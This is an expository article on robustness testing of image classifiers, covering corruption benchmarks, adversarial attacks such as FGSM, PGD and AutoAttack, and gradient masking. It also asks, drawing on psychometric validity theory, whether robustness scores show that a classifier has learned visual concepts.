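# Robustness tests for image classifiers and whether they measure learned visual concepts

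## What a classifier is and what the two tests ask of it

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one name from a fixed list of categories, such as "dog" or "ship". Robustness tests change the image in a way that should leave its category alone, then check whether the classifier still returns the right name. The two main kinds are corruption tests, which apply ordinary damage such as blur, noise or fog and average the results, and adversarial tests, which search for the small change to each image that most disrupts the classifier's output. Engineers care about both because classifiers are used in cars and hospitals, where images are often poor and sometimes deliberately altered to cause errors. Researchers have also taken the scores as evidence about whether a classifier has learned the visual concept behind a label. Here, a visual concept means the category as competent people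 apply it, together with the visible cues that justify applying it.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers between 0 and 255 that give the brightness of red, green and blue. The cat photograph in the course notes *First Approaches for Image Classification* is 248 pixels wide and 400 tall, so the classifier's input is an array of 248 × 400 × 3 = 297,600 numbers. The array does not indicate which pixels belong to the cat.

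The simplest classifier only multiplies and adds. For every category it holds one weight per input number, plus a constant, the bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, sums the products, adds the bias, and the result is that category's class score. The category with the highest score is the answer. Lecture slides by Batra work this through for an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the bias is 3.2, so the dog score is

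$$1.5 \times 56 + 1.3 \times 231 + 2.1 \times 24 + 0 \times 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.$$

The same sum with the other weights gives −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship", and the classifier outputs "dog". (The slide shows 61.95 for "ship" because it leaves out the bias.)

A neural network chains many such steps, with a simple non-linear operation between them, so that each layer works on the output of the layer before. Most networks in this field are convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small block of weights at every position in the image. The last step still yields one score per category.

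A function known as softmax then converts the scores into class probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for ship become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These add up to one whatever the image contains, so a classifier with only these three names on its list will divide all the probability among them even when the photograph shows a teapot. A probability of 0.9 for "dog" therefore means that "dog" scored well above the other names on the list, but the image may not look much like a dog.

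### Training, test sets and clean accuracy

Training sets the classifier's weights, starting from arbitrary values and using a large set of images with correct labels. A loss function assigns each answer a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The training algorithm calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over the whole set many times.

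Researchers then run the trained classifier on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. Its clean accuracy is the share of these images that it labels correctly when they are unaltered.

Two datasets recur throughout the literature, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, one of which is dog, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its standard task has 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists clean error rates on ImageNet of 43.5% for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and 23.9% for the later and deeper ResNet-50, so their clean accuracies are 56.5% and 76.1%.

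Clean accuracy can be misleading evidence about concepts because the test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so a shortcut that works on one set also works on the other. If most dogs in a collection stood on grass, a classifier could label many of them correctly by detecting the grass.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) turned this worry into a research field. The team started from the natural expectation that if a network labels an image correctly, it should give the same label to any image that differs from it by a minute amount, since minute changes do not turn one kind of object into another. To test this, they held the network's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For a set of photographs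 that AlexNet had labelled correctly, they found changes too faint for a person to notice that made the network label every one of them "ostrich". An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

On images of handwritten digits, a network still reached 51% accuracy under strong random noise, while far smaller changes chosen to mislead it reduced accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered images that misled one network also misled networks with a different layout or networks trained on different images, so the errors could not be due to one network's particular weights. Szegedy and his co-authors asked how a network could do so well on new images and yet fail on images that people cannot tell apart from them. They suggested that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set practically never contains one, but so densely scattered that one lies close to almost every test image.

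A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose every input to the multiply-and-add classifier changes by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that every change raises the score. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even if $\epsilon$ stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If the weights are all the same size, these changes move the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as random changes of the same size typically do, because random changes mostly cancel out. This would explain why random noise is a poor guide to the effect of chosen changes. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy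 hypothesised that they behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply, and showed that a quick attack based on that assumption worked on many of them.

They took the failures to mean that classifiers with excellent test results were "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They called the good results a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only along the route where visitors normally pass. Their reasoning was that no person's use of the word "dog" depends on whether a pixel has the value 117 or 118, so a network whose answer depends on a few thousand such differences must be using something other than what people use.

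*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) says more mildly that current models are "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". Unlike the Potemkin picture, this allows that a network may have learned something of the concept, though not securely. Goodfellow and colleagues also qualify the charge in their 2014 paper. They call the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided" because shallow linear models have the same weakness and, unlike deep networks, cannot represent a function that resists small changes. Ordinary training, however, does nothing to make a deep network find such a function. On that account, the ostrich errors show what ordinary training produces but reveal little about what a network could learn. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is still concerned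 with how general the weakness is.

### How to measure a small change

A test of small changes needs a definition of "small". The change, $\delta$, is the list of amounts added to the pixel values. A norm gives the size of this list as a single number, and the literature mostly uses two norms. The L-infinity norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

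Suppose a grey image has three pixels, with values 100, 150 and 200, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200. The change is (3, −4, 0). Its L-infinity norm is 4, and its L2 norm is $\sqrt{9+16+0} = 5$. The table compares this change with two others, under an L-infinity limit of 4 and an L2 limit of 6.

| Change | L-infinity norm | L2 norm | Within L-infinity limit of 4? | Within L2 limit of 6? |
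|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | yes | yes |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 6.9 | yes | no |
| (0, 0, 6) | 6 | 6 | no | yes |

An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel, so an attacker can alter every pixel slightly but none strongly. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few pixels. A classifier can withstand every change allowed under one limit and fail under the other, so a robustness figure cannot be interpreted unless its norm is given.

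The size limit is written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes one step of brightness 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for limits near that value because an 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than one step, and a classifier has no reason to respond to differences below the precision of its input. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, with an epsilon of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of the image encoding after the network converted the pixel values. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is larger, 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which allows each of the 3,072 numbers to move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. This limit is too large to justify by file precision and rests instead on a judgement that people would still give the image the same name.

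### The two formulas

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label, drawn from a distribution $D$ of labelled images. Clean accuracy is the probability that $f(x) = y$. The two tests alter the image first:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big]$$

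The first formula, from Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies each corruption in a set $C$, such as a particular strength of blur, to the test images and averages the resulting accuracies ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average). In the second formula, $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the minimum runs over all changes within the limit. An image therefore counts as a success only if no permitted change makes the classifier get it wrong. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so adversarial robustness can never exceed clean accuracy.

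The position of the minimum in the formula can change a classifier's score. Hendrycks and Dietterich put it outside the probability, which, read literally, means that the same change is applied to every image. In practice, attacks choose a separate change for each image, as in the formula that Mądry and colleagues use. For example, suppose a classifier is tested on five images with five permitted changes, and each change makes it misclassify a different one of the images and no others. Its accuracy is 80% averaged over all twenty-five combinations, and also 80% under the worst single change for all images, but zero under the worst change for each image.

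The corruptions in $C$ are also the same for every model, whereas the worst $\delta$ depends on the model under test. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of the main differences between the two fields, and defines corruption robustness with the added condition that the training images must not contain the corruptions in $C$. Trying every $\delta$ is computationally infeasible, so adversarial testers rely on attack algorithms that search for a bad one and may miss the worst.

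Adversarial training is training on images that an attack has altered, with their original labels. As training proceeds, the attack keeps producing new alterations against the current weights, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a contest over the loss $L$, in which the weights $\theta$ minimise what the attack maximises:

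$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training can work well against the attack used during training. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result was for one quick attack, and the network still assigned high confidence to its remaining wrong answers.

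Both tests keep the label $y$ fixed while the image changes, which is fair because people would still give the image the same label. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse human viewers, and they hoped their benchmark would lead to networks that do not rely on "spurious correlations or cues inessential to the object's class". A photo of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added or every pixel shifts by one step in 255. If a classifier keeps answering "dog" through all of these changes, has it learned what a dog looks like, and does a changed answer show that it hasn't?

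## Stating what a robustness score is supposed to show

The meaning of "learned" determines whether a changed answer shows that a classifier never learned what a dog looks like. The claim that a classifier has learned the concept "dog" can mean any of three things, and a robustness score bears differently on each.

### Three claims about dogs

The boundary claim is that the model sorts images into dogs and other things as people do, even when the images are unusual. It concerns only the model's answers. An image counts against the claim if people readily call it a dog and the model doesn't, or if the model calls it a dog and it shows something else. Unusual views are a good place to look for such errors. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions a network that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road "snowplow", and a photograph of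 a dog lying on its back would be a similar test. A single error proves little, because people disagree about some images and misjudge others. A pattern of errors on images that people find easy is much stronger evidence against the claim.

The cue claim is that the model sorts images by the same visible properties that people use, such as the shape of the muzzle and ears. Ordinary photographs rarely test this because a dog's outline and fur both indicate the same label, so the tester needs images in which the cues conflict. Firestone notes that many networks label a picture "elephant" when it has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, while people see a cat with odd skin. A similar error on an image with a dog's outline would count against the cue claim, even if the model labelled every ordinary dog correctly.

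The representation claim is that the model has an internal state that stands for dogs, or for parts of dogs, and that this state drives its answer. If a researcher finds a group of values inside the network that rises whenever an image shows a dog, but the network still answers "dog" after those values are set to zero, then they do not drive the answer, and the claim needs a different internal state to support it. Robustness tests record only final answers, so they can provide only indirect evidence about this claim.

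One claim can be true of a model while another is false. A model that identifies dogs by muzzle and ears but also labels wolves as dogs uses the same cues as people but draws the boundary in the wrong place. Goodfellow and colleagues complained that networks miss the "true underlying concepts" but did not say which claim they were denying. Hendrycks and Dietterich were more specific: they hoped for networks that ignore inessential cues, which concerns the cue claim.

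### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer vision researchers did, because they too use test scores to infer things they cannot observe, such as anxiety or intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the vocabulary that a committee of the American Psychological Association had developed for the problem. They treated validity as a property of the inferences drawn from a test: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A robustness score can therefore be good evidence for one statement about a model and poor evidence for another.

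A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of everything the tester cares about. For robustness, that would be every change to an image of a dog after which the image still shows a dog, and likewise for other classes. An adversarial test covers one well-defined part of this range, the changes smaller than epsilon, and leaves out changes such as turning the dog around. Corruption suites are more varied, but it is unclear what they sample from. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the suites for typically grouping corruptions by benchmark design and not by how images form. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world. The mix of corruptions in a suite affects the score. A model with 90% accuracy under each kind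 of blur and 50% under each kind of noise scores 80% on a suite of three blurs and one noise, and 60% on a suite of one blur and three noises.

Criterion validity is the agreement between a test's scores and some outside measure, called the criterion. It is predictive validity if the tester collects the criterion later, and concurrent validity if the tester collects both at about the same time. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but finds that the block test predicts something that does matter. Similarly, if a fog score predicts how many dogs a car's camera will miss next winter, the carmaker can use it without taking a view on whether the classifier has learned any concepts.

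A score may predict how models will rank on other data without predicting their scores there. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews studies of ImageNet models in which scores fell sharply on new datasets but the order of the models stayed stable. For instance, Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other classification tasks and found almost the same order. These studies measured ordinary accuracy, so robustness scores would need separate studies.

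The claim that a model has learned a concept needs construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl require whenever no criterion or defined range of items fully captures the quality in question. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what the test measures. If someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, however, the correlation could also be explained by academic aspiration. The aspiration explanation looks implausible if the test also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This reasoning depends on a set of stated relations between the quality and observable things, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network.

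For dogs, the network might include the expectation that a model with the concept recognises dogs in drawings and odd poses and does not mistake wolves for dogs. Across many models, robustness scores should then rise and fall with these abilities and depend much less on whether the training images included blur. Cronbach and Meehl also borrow a check from the psychologist Gulliksen. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if schoolwork improves too, and poor validity if it doesn't. Adversarial training is a kind of coaching, so when it raises robust accuracy, researchers should test whether the model also gets better at recognising unusual dogs.

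Validity in this sense comes in degrees. Suppose scores on a creativity test correlate at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, this suggests that at least 36% of the variation is relevant, so the relevant share seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Researchers with robustness scores for many models could make the same calculation, using the amount of blur in each model's training data as the irrelevant quantity.

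Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, later treated the other kinds of validity as parts of construct validity and described two main ways a score can mislead. The test may leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure, or something unrelated to that quality may affect the scores. For example, difficult prose makes a science exam too hard for poor readers, and a familiar passage makes a reading exam too easy for anyone who knows the text. Robustness tests can have both problems. A test of small pixel changes leaves out pose, and a blur that was already in the training images can make a test too easy, as the familiar passage does.

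### Matching the claim to the evidence

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) adapt these ideas to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which can't. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. In their example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook is a modest step. Claiming that it has human-expert reasoning is a much larger one, because such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability.

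Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues treat the kinds of validity separately, partly because a score that predicts something useful is worth having even if people disagree about what it measures. This seems right for robustness scores, since a carmaker and a researcher interested in concepts want different things from them. The table applies their scheme to a hypothetical result of 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255.

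| Claim | What it is about | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model labels 70% of these images correctly under these attacks | the measured quantity | a check that the attack code works |
| It would do about as well on new images and against other attacks | the same quantity in a new setting | fresh images and different attacks |
| A car using it would miss fewer dogs than a car using a model that scores 50% | another measurable quantity | road data showing that the score predicts misses |
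| It has learned what a dog looks like | a construct | agreement with other measures of the concept, and results that exclude rival explanations |

In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) apply similar standards to claims about successful attacks. They studied contrastive encoders such as CLIP, which are networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers and are trained to give similar lists to a picture and its caption. An attacker can alter a picture until its list resembles the list for "dog". Attackers commonly report this similarity as evidence that the picture has taken on the concept, but they measure it with the attacked encoder, and the attack was designed to raise it.

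Yang and Zhou arrange the evidence in five levels, and evidence at one level does not establish the next. From lowest to highest, the levels are the attacker's choice of target, similarity inside the attacked encoder, recognition by an independent model, effects on later tasks such as captioning, and recognition by people.

A separate ResNet-50 scored the altered images to test whether similarity came with independent recognition. The measure was how far its score for the target category rose relative to other categories, minus the average rise for 16 randomly chosen categories. Images blended half and half with real photographs of the target provided a reference level of 5.37. At an epsilon of 64/255, plain CLIP reached a similarity of 0.49, but the independent score rose by only 0.79. TeCoA, a version of CLIP with additional adversarial training, had a lower similarity, 0.32, but a rise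 of 5.24.

Ranking these two encoders by similarity gives the wrong order for independent recognition. Low similarity is not a good sign in general either, because another encoder, SigLIP, had low values on both measures. Within each adversarially trained encoder, however, images that gained more similarity tended to gain more independent recognition. No encoder's average reached the reference level, although a repeat of the calibration gave 4.65, and Yang and Zhou treat the closest results as undecided. They make no claim about human perception because no people judged the images.

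Robust accuracy has the advantage of comparing the model's answers with correct labels. But this comparison shows only whether the answers are correct. Claims about the cues the model uses or its internal states require other evidence.

### From failure to "no concept"

Suppose that a small change to an image makes a model call a dog an ostrich. The wrong answer shows that at least one of three conditions failed: the model has the concept, it receives the image in a usable form, and the test lets its output reflect what it has learned. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which condition failed. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about failed predictions in general, where the test may not measure the quality, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may be badly designed.

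Firestone develops this into a defence of image classifiers, using a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). A native speaker who says "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, but they know something about gravity, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats.

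Classifiers and people also work under different constraints. A network receives exact pixel values, while people view the image on a screen and can't see its finest details. Some adversarial changes are too small to appear on an 8-bit display. A network that labels patterned noise "crossword puzzle" also had to choose a label from a fixed list, and people given a similarly restricted choice agree with networks more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalyzes those data and disputes their interpretation, but still finds agreement above chance. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that critics may be scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

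These arguments do not apply to every failure. An 8-bit display can show a change of eight brightness steps, and anyone can see heavy blur or fog. Firestone also describes a study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether simple shapes were the same or different, a trivial task for people. All nine performed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Limited human eyesight cannot explain this gap, since people did better, and neither can the response options, since people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that the failure reflects a deep difference between these networks and people.

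Researchers who blame an adversarial failure on a constraint should remove that constraint and see whether the failure disappears, as psychologists did with the puppet shows. Otherwise, they could attribute any failure to "performance", and no result could contradict them.

The defence also supports some claims better than others. A network may have an internal state for dogs, and the attack may disrupt only the steps between that state and the answer. In that case the representation claim is still partly true, because the state exists, though it no longer determines the answer on those images. The boundary claim is false for those images, because people would still call them dogs but the network does not. If clean accuracy is high, the network may still agree with people about ordinary photographs.

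### From success to "concept learned"

Inferring from a good score that a classifier has learned a concept is even riskier. Suppose that every dog in a collection of photographs wears a bright red collar and nothing else in the collection is strongly red. A toy classifier finds the pixel where red most exceeds green and labels a photograph "dog" if the difference is greater than 100. The difference is at least 200 in the dog photographs and at most 20 in the others. With an epsilon of 8/255, an attacker can change red and green by up to 8 each, which changes the difference by at most 16. The difference therefore stays at 184 or above for dogs and at 36 or below for everything else. No label changes, so robust accuracy is 100% against every permitted attack.

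The classifier would also do well on some corruptions. Fog that replaces 40% of each pixel's colour with grey still leaves a difference of 120, and a blur much narrower than the collar leaves its centre red. But the classifier labels a fire engine as a dog and misses every dog without a collar. The boundary and cue claims are both false, and the classifier's only relevant internal state represents redness. Both robustness formulas average over images from one distribution and altered copies of them, so errors on other images do not affect the score.

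Robustness is therefore not enough to establish any of the three claims. A strict boundary claim that covers altered images does require robustness, because it is true only if the model answers correctly whenever people would still see a dog. The cue and representation claims require robustness only under further assumptions about the model's input and the test format.

A good score can still be evidence that a classifier learned the concept, if rival explanations would have made that score less likely. The collar classifier also scores 100%, so however demanding the test was, that score gives no reason to think a classifier learned the concept rather than the collar.

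The simplest alternative explanation for a high score on an adversarial test is that the attack was weak, in which case a stronger attack would lower the score. In a corruption test, the model may have seen the same corruption during training, so a high score on foggy images may show only that it has learned to handle fog. Testing it on an unfamiliar kind of damage would help show whether this is the case.

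Both tests are vulnerable to the collar problem, which researchers call shortcut learning, where the model relies on some other cue that predicts the label and survives the changes. Images that separate the cue from the dog can expose this. The model's category may also be too wide. If its "dog" category includes wolves, foxes and most other furry animals with pointed muzzles, a picture of a dog has to change a great deal before it no longer fits. CIFAR-10 has no class for wolves or foxes, so a model could call every one of them a dog without lowering its accuracy on that dataset.

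## Running and scoring an adversarial test

A weak attack alone can produce a high score, so a reader has to know how testers calculate it. They choose a norm, an epsilon and one or more attacks, run the attacks on a fixed set of test images, and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. An image that the classifier got wrong before any attack counts as a failure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L-infinity norm. Of the 10,000 test images, the model labeled 9,360 correctly before the attacks. The attacks caused it to mislabel 1,832 of those, leaving 7,528 correct.

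### Choosing the norm and epsilon

Most testers take their limits from earlier papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow quite different changes. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can move all 3,072 numbers in an image by only 2.3 brightness steps each, but can move a single number by 127 steps, half the range, if the others stay the same.

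All these limits, like the 8/255 discussed earlier, assume that no allowed change alters the true category. Croce and colleagues state this assumption, but nobody checks the altered images one by one. If a permitted change turned an image of a dog into an image of a cat, a model that correctly answered "cat" would be marked wrong.

Testing fewer images also makes a score less precise. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) used the full test set for most datasets but only 1,000 images for ImageNet, where one model scored 27.6%. With 1,000 images, chance in the choice of images can shift such a score by almost three percentage points either way, compared with less than one point with 10,000 images.

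### One step along the gradient

At an L-infinity limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which gives about 10^3,780 permitted images around a single photograph. That is too many to try, so most attacks use the gradient to choose how to change the image. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, showing how fast the loss rises as that number increases. An attack uses these slopes to adjust the pixels while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training uses similar slopes to adjust the weights. Computing the gradient requires full access to the model, which the attacker has in the standard tests.

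The quick attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. The attacker runs the image through the network, calculates the loss for the correct label, and works backwards through the layers to get the 3,072 slopes. Each number then moves by the full epsilon, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

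Finally, the attacker resets any value outside the valid pixel range to the nearest limit of that range. The formula ignores the size of each slope because an L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so changing one value by less than the maximum doesn't allow a larger change to any other.

The multiply-and-add classifier from the first section shows how much this achieves. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by a margin that the classifier calculates from 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The slopes of the margin are simply these weights. An attacker who moves every input by 8/255 against its weight lowers the margin by

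$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Random directions, which mostly cancel out, typically move the margin by only

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

A dog photograph with a margin of 0.5 therefore ends up at −0.46 and gets the label "cat". Random changes would need about 29 times their typical effect to do the same. At an epsilon of 4/255, the chosen change lowers the margin by only 0.48, which leaves it at 0.02, and the label remains "dog". Whether the classifier passes on this photograph depends on the epsilon used.

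### Projected gradient descent

In a linear model, one gradient step finds the worst permitted change because the slopes are the same everywhere. In a deep network, the slopes vary from image to image, so a slope that is correct at the original photograph may be wrong eight brightness levels away. If the loss peaks after three levels and falls by the eighth, a single step of eight levels misses the peak.

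Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every number a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any number that has crossed the limit to the limit, and keep all numbers within the valid pixel range.
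5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and perhaps start again from another random point.

Step 4 is the projection. If a pixel value starts at 100 with a limit of eight steps and moves up three at a time, it goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. In the L2 norm, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is within epsilon. For the L-infinity norm, the complete update is

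$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ the projection. (The name comes from methods that minimise a function, although here the attack climbs the loss.)

### Why a weak attack inflates the score

An image passes the test if the attack finds no harmful change, even if one exists. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Suppose 40 of 100 images are truly robust, meaning that no harmful change exists for them, and an attack finds harmful changes for half of the other 60. The test then gives 70% robust accuracy when the true figure is 40%.

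An attack can miss harmful changes because of poor settings, such as too few rounds or the wrong step size. It can also miss them because of gradient masking, where harmful changes exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Rescaling a classifier's scores is enough to cause this. In the example from the first section, scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for ship gave "dog" a probability of 0.67. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves every answer the same, since the highest score is still the highest. But the probability of "dog" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The slopes of the usual loss then all become zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. As a result, the classifier scores higher on the test even though it is just as vulnerable as before.

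Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. An improved version of PGD that used the ordinary loss only lowered its accuracy to 79.67%, which made the model look almost immune, but a combination of four attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Almost all of the slopes of the loss, which PGD follows, were zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant gave PGD a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

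Defences can also hide the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three forms. Gradients are shattered if the defence includes a step without usable slopes, such as rounding every pixel to a few brightness levels. They are stochastic if the defence alters the image or network at random, so the slopes differ on every run. They vanish or explode if the defence passes the image through a network many times, because the slopes of successive passes multiply.

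Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed a way around each form. For instance, an attacker can replace a rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the slopes, or average the slopes over many runs of a random defence. These techniques circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. A defence of this kind only makes the search harder, so it gives no reason to think that the model has a better grasp of dogs.

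### What the four attacks in AutoAttack add

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that test results would not depend on how well each team tuned its own attack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a classifier passes on an image only if all four fail.

APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice epsilon to search widely, and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

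APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which removes the scaling problem. In its simplest form, for an image that the classifier labels correctly, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_{1} - z_{2}}{z_{1} - z_{3}},$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest scores in descending order. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give −0.5, and so do scores of 2,000, 1,000 and 0. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.

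The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and succeeds if that change is smaller than epsilon. PGD instead searches for the most damaging change within that limit. Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error.

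Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random components. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for models by Mądry, Pang, Chan and Xiao, each with colleagues. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for the first three models and 0.031, which is almost the same, for Xiao's.

| Model | Clean accuracy | After APGD-CE | After APGD-DLR | After FAB | After Square | After all four | Originally reported |
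|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Pang's model would have seemed one of the most robust in the world if tested with APGD-CE alone, but APGD with the other loss reduces its accuracy to zero. On Xiao's model, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack found the most. The attacks roughly agree only on Mądry's adversarially trained model. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the 49 models, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. Many robustness claims published in those years therefore depended on the weakness of the attack used.

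AutoAttack can miss harmful changes too. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on Xiao's model from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. Talluri (2026), reviewing later work in *AUTO-ART*, credits Guo and colleagues with an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier pattern and is a reason to treat even a standardised score as provisional.

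### Which models RobustBench admits

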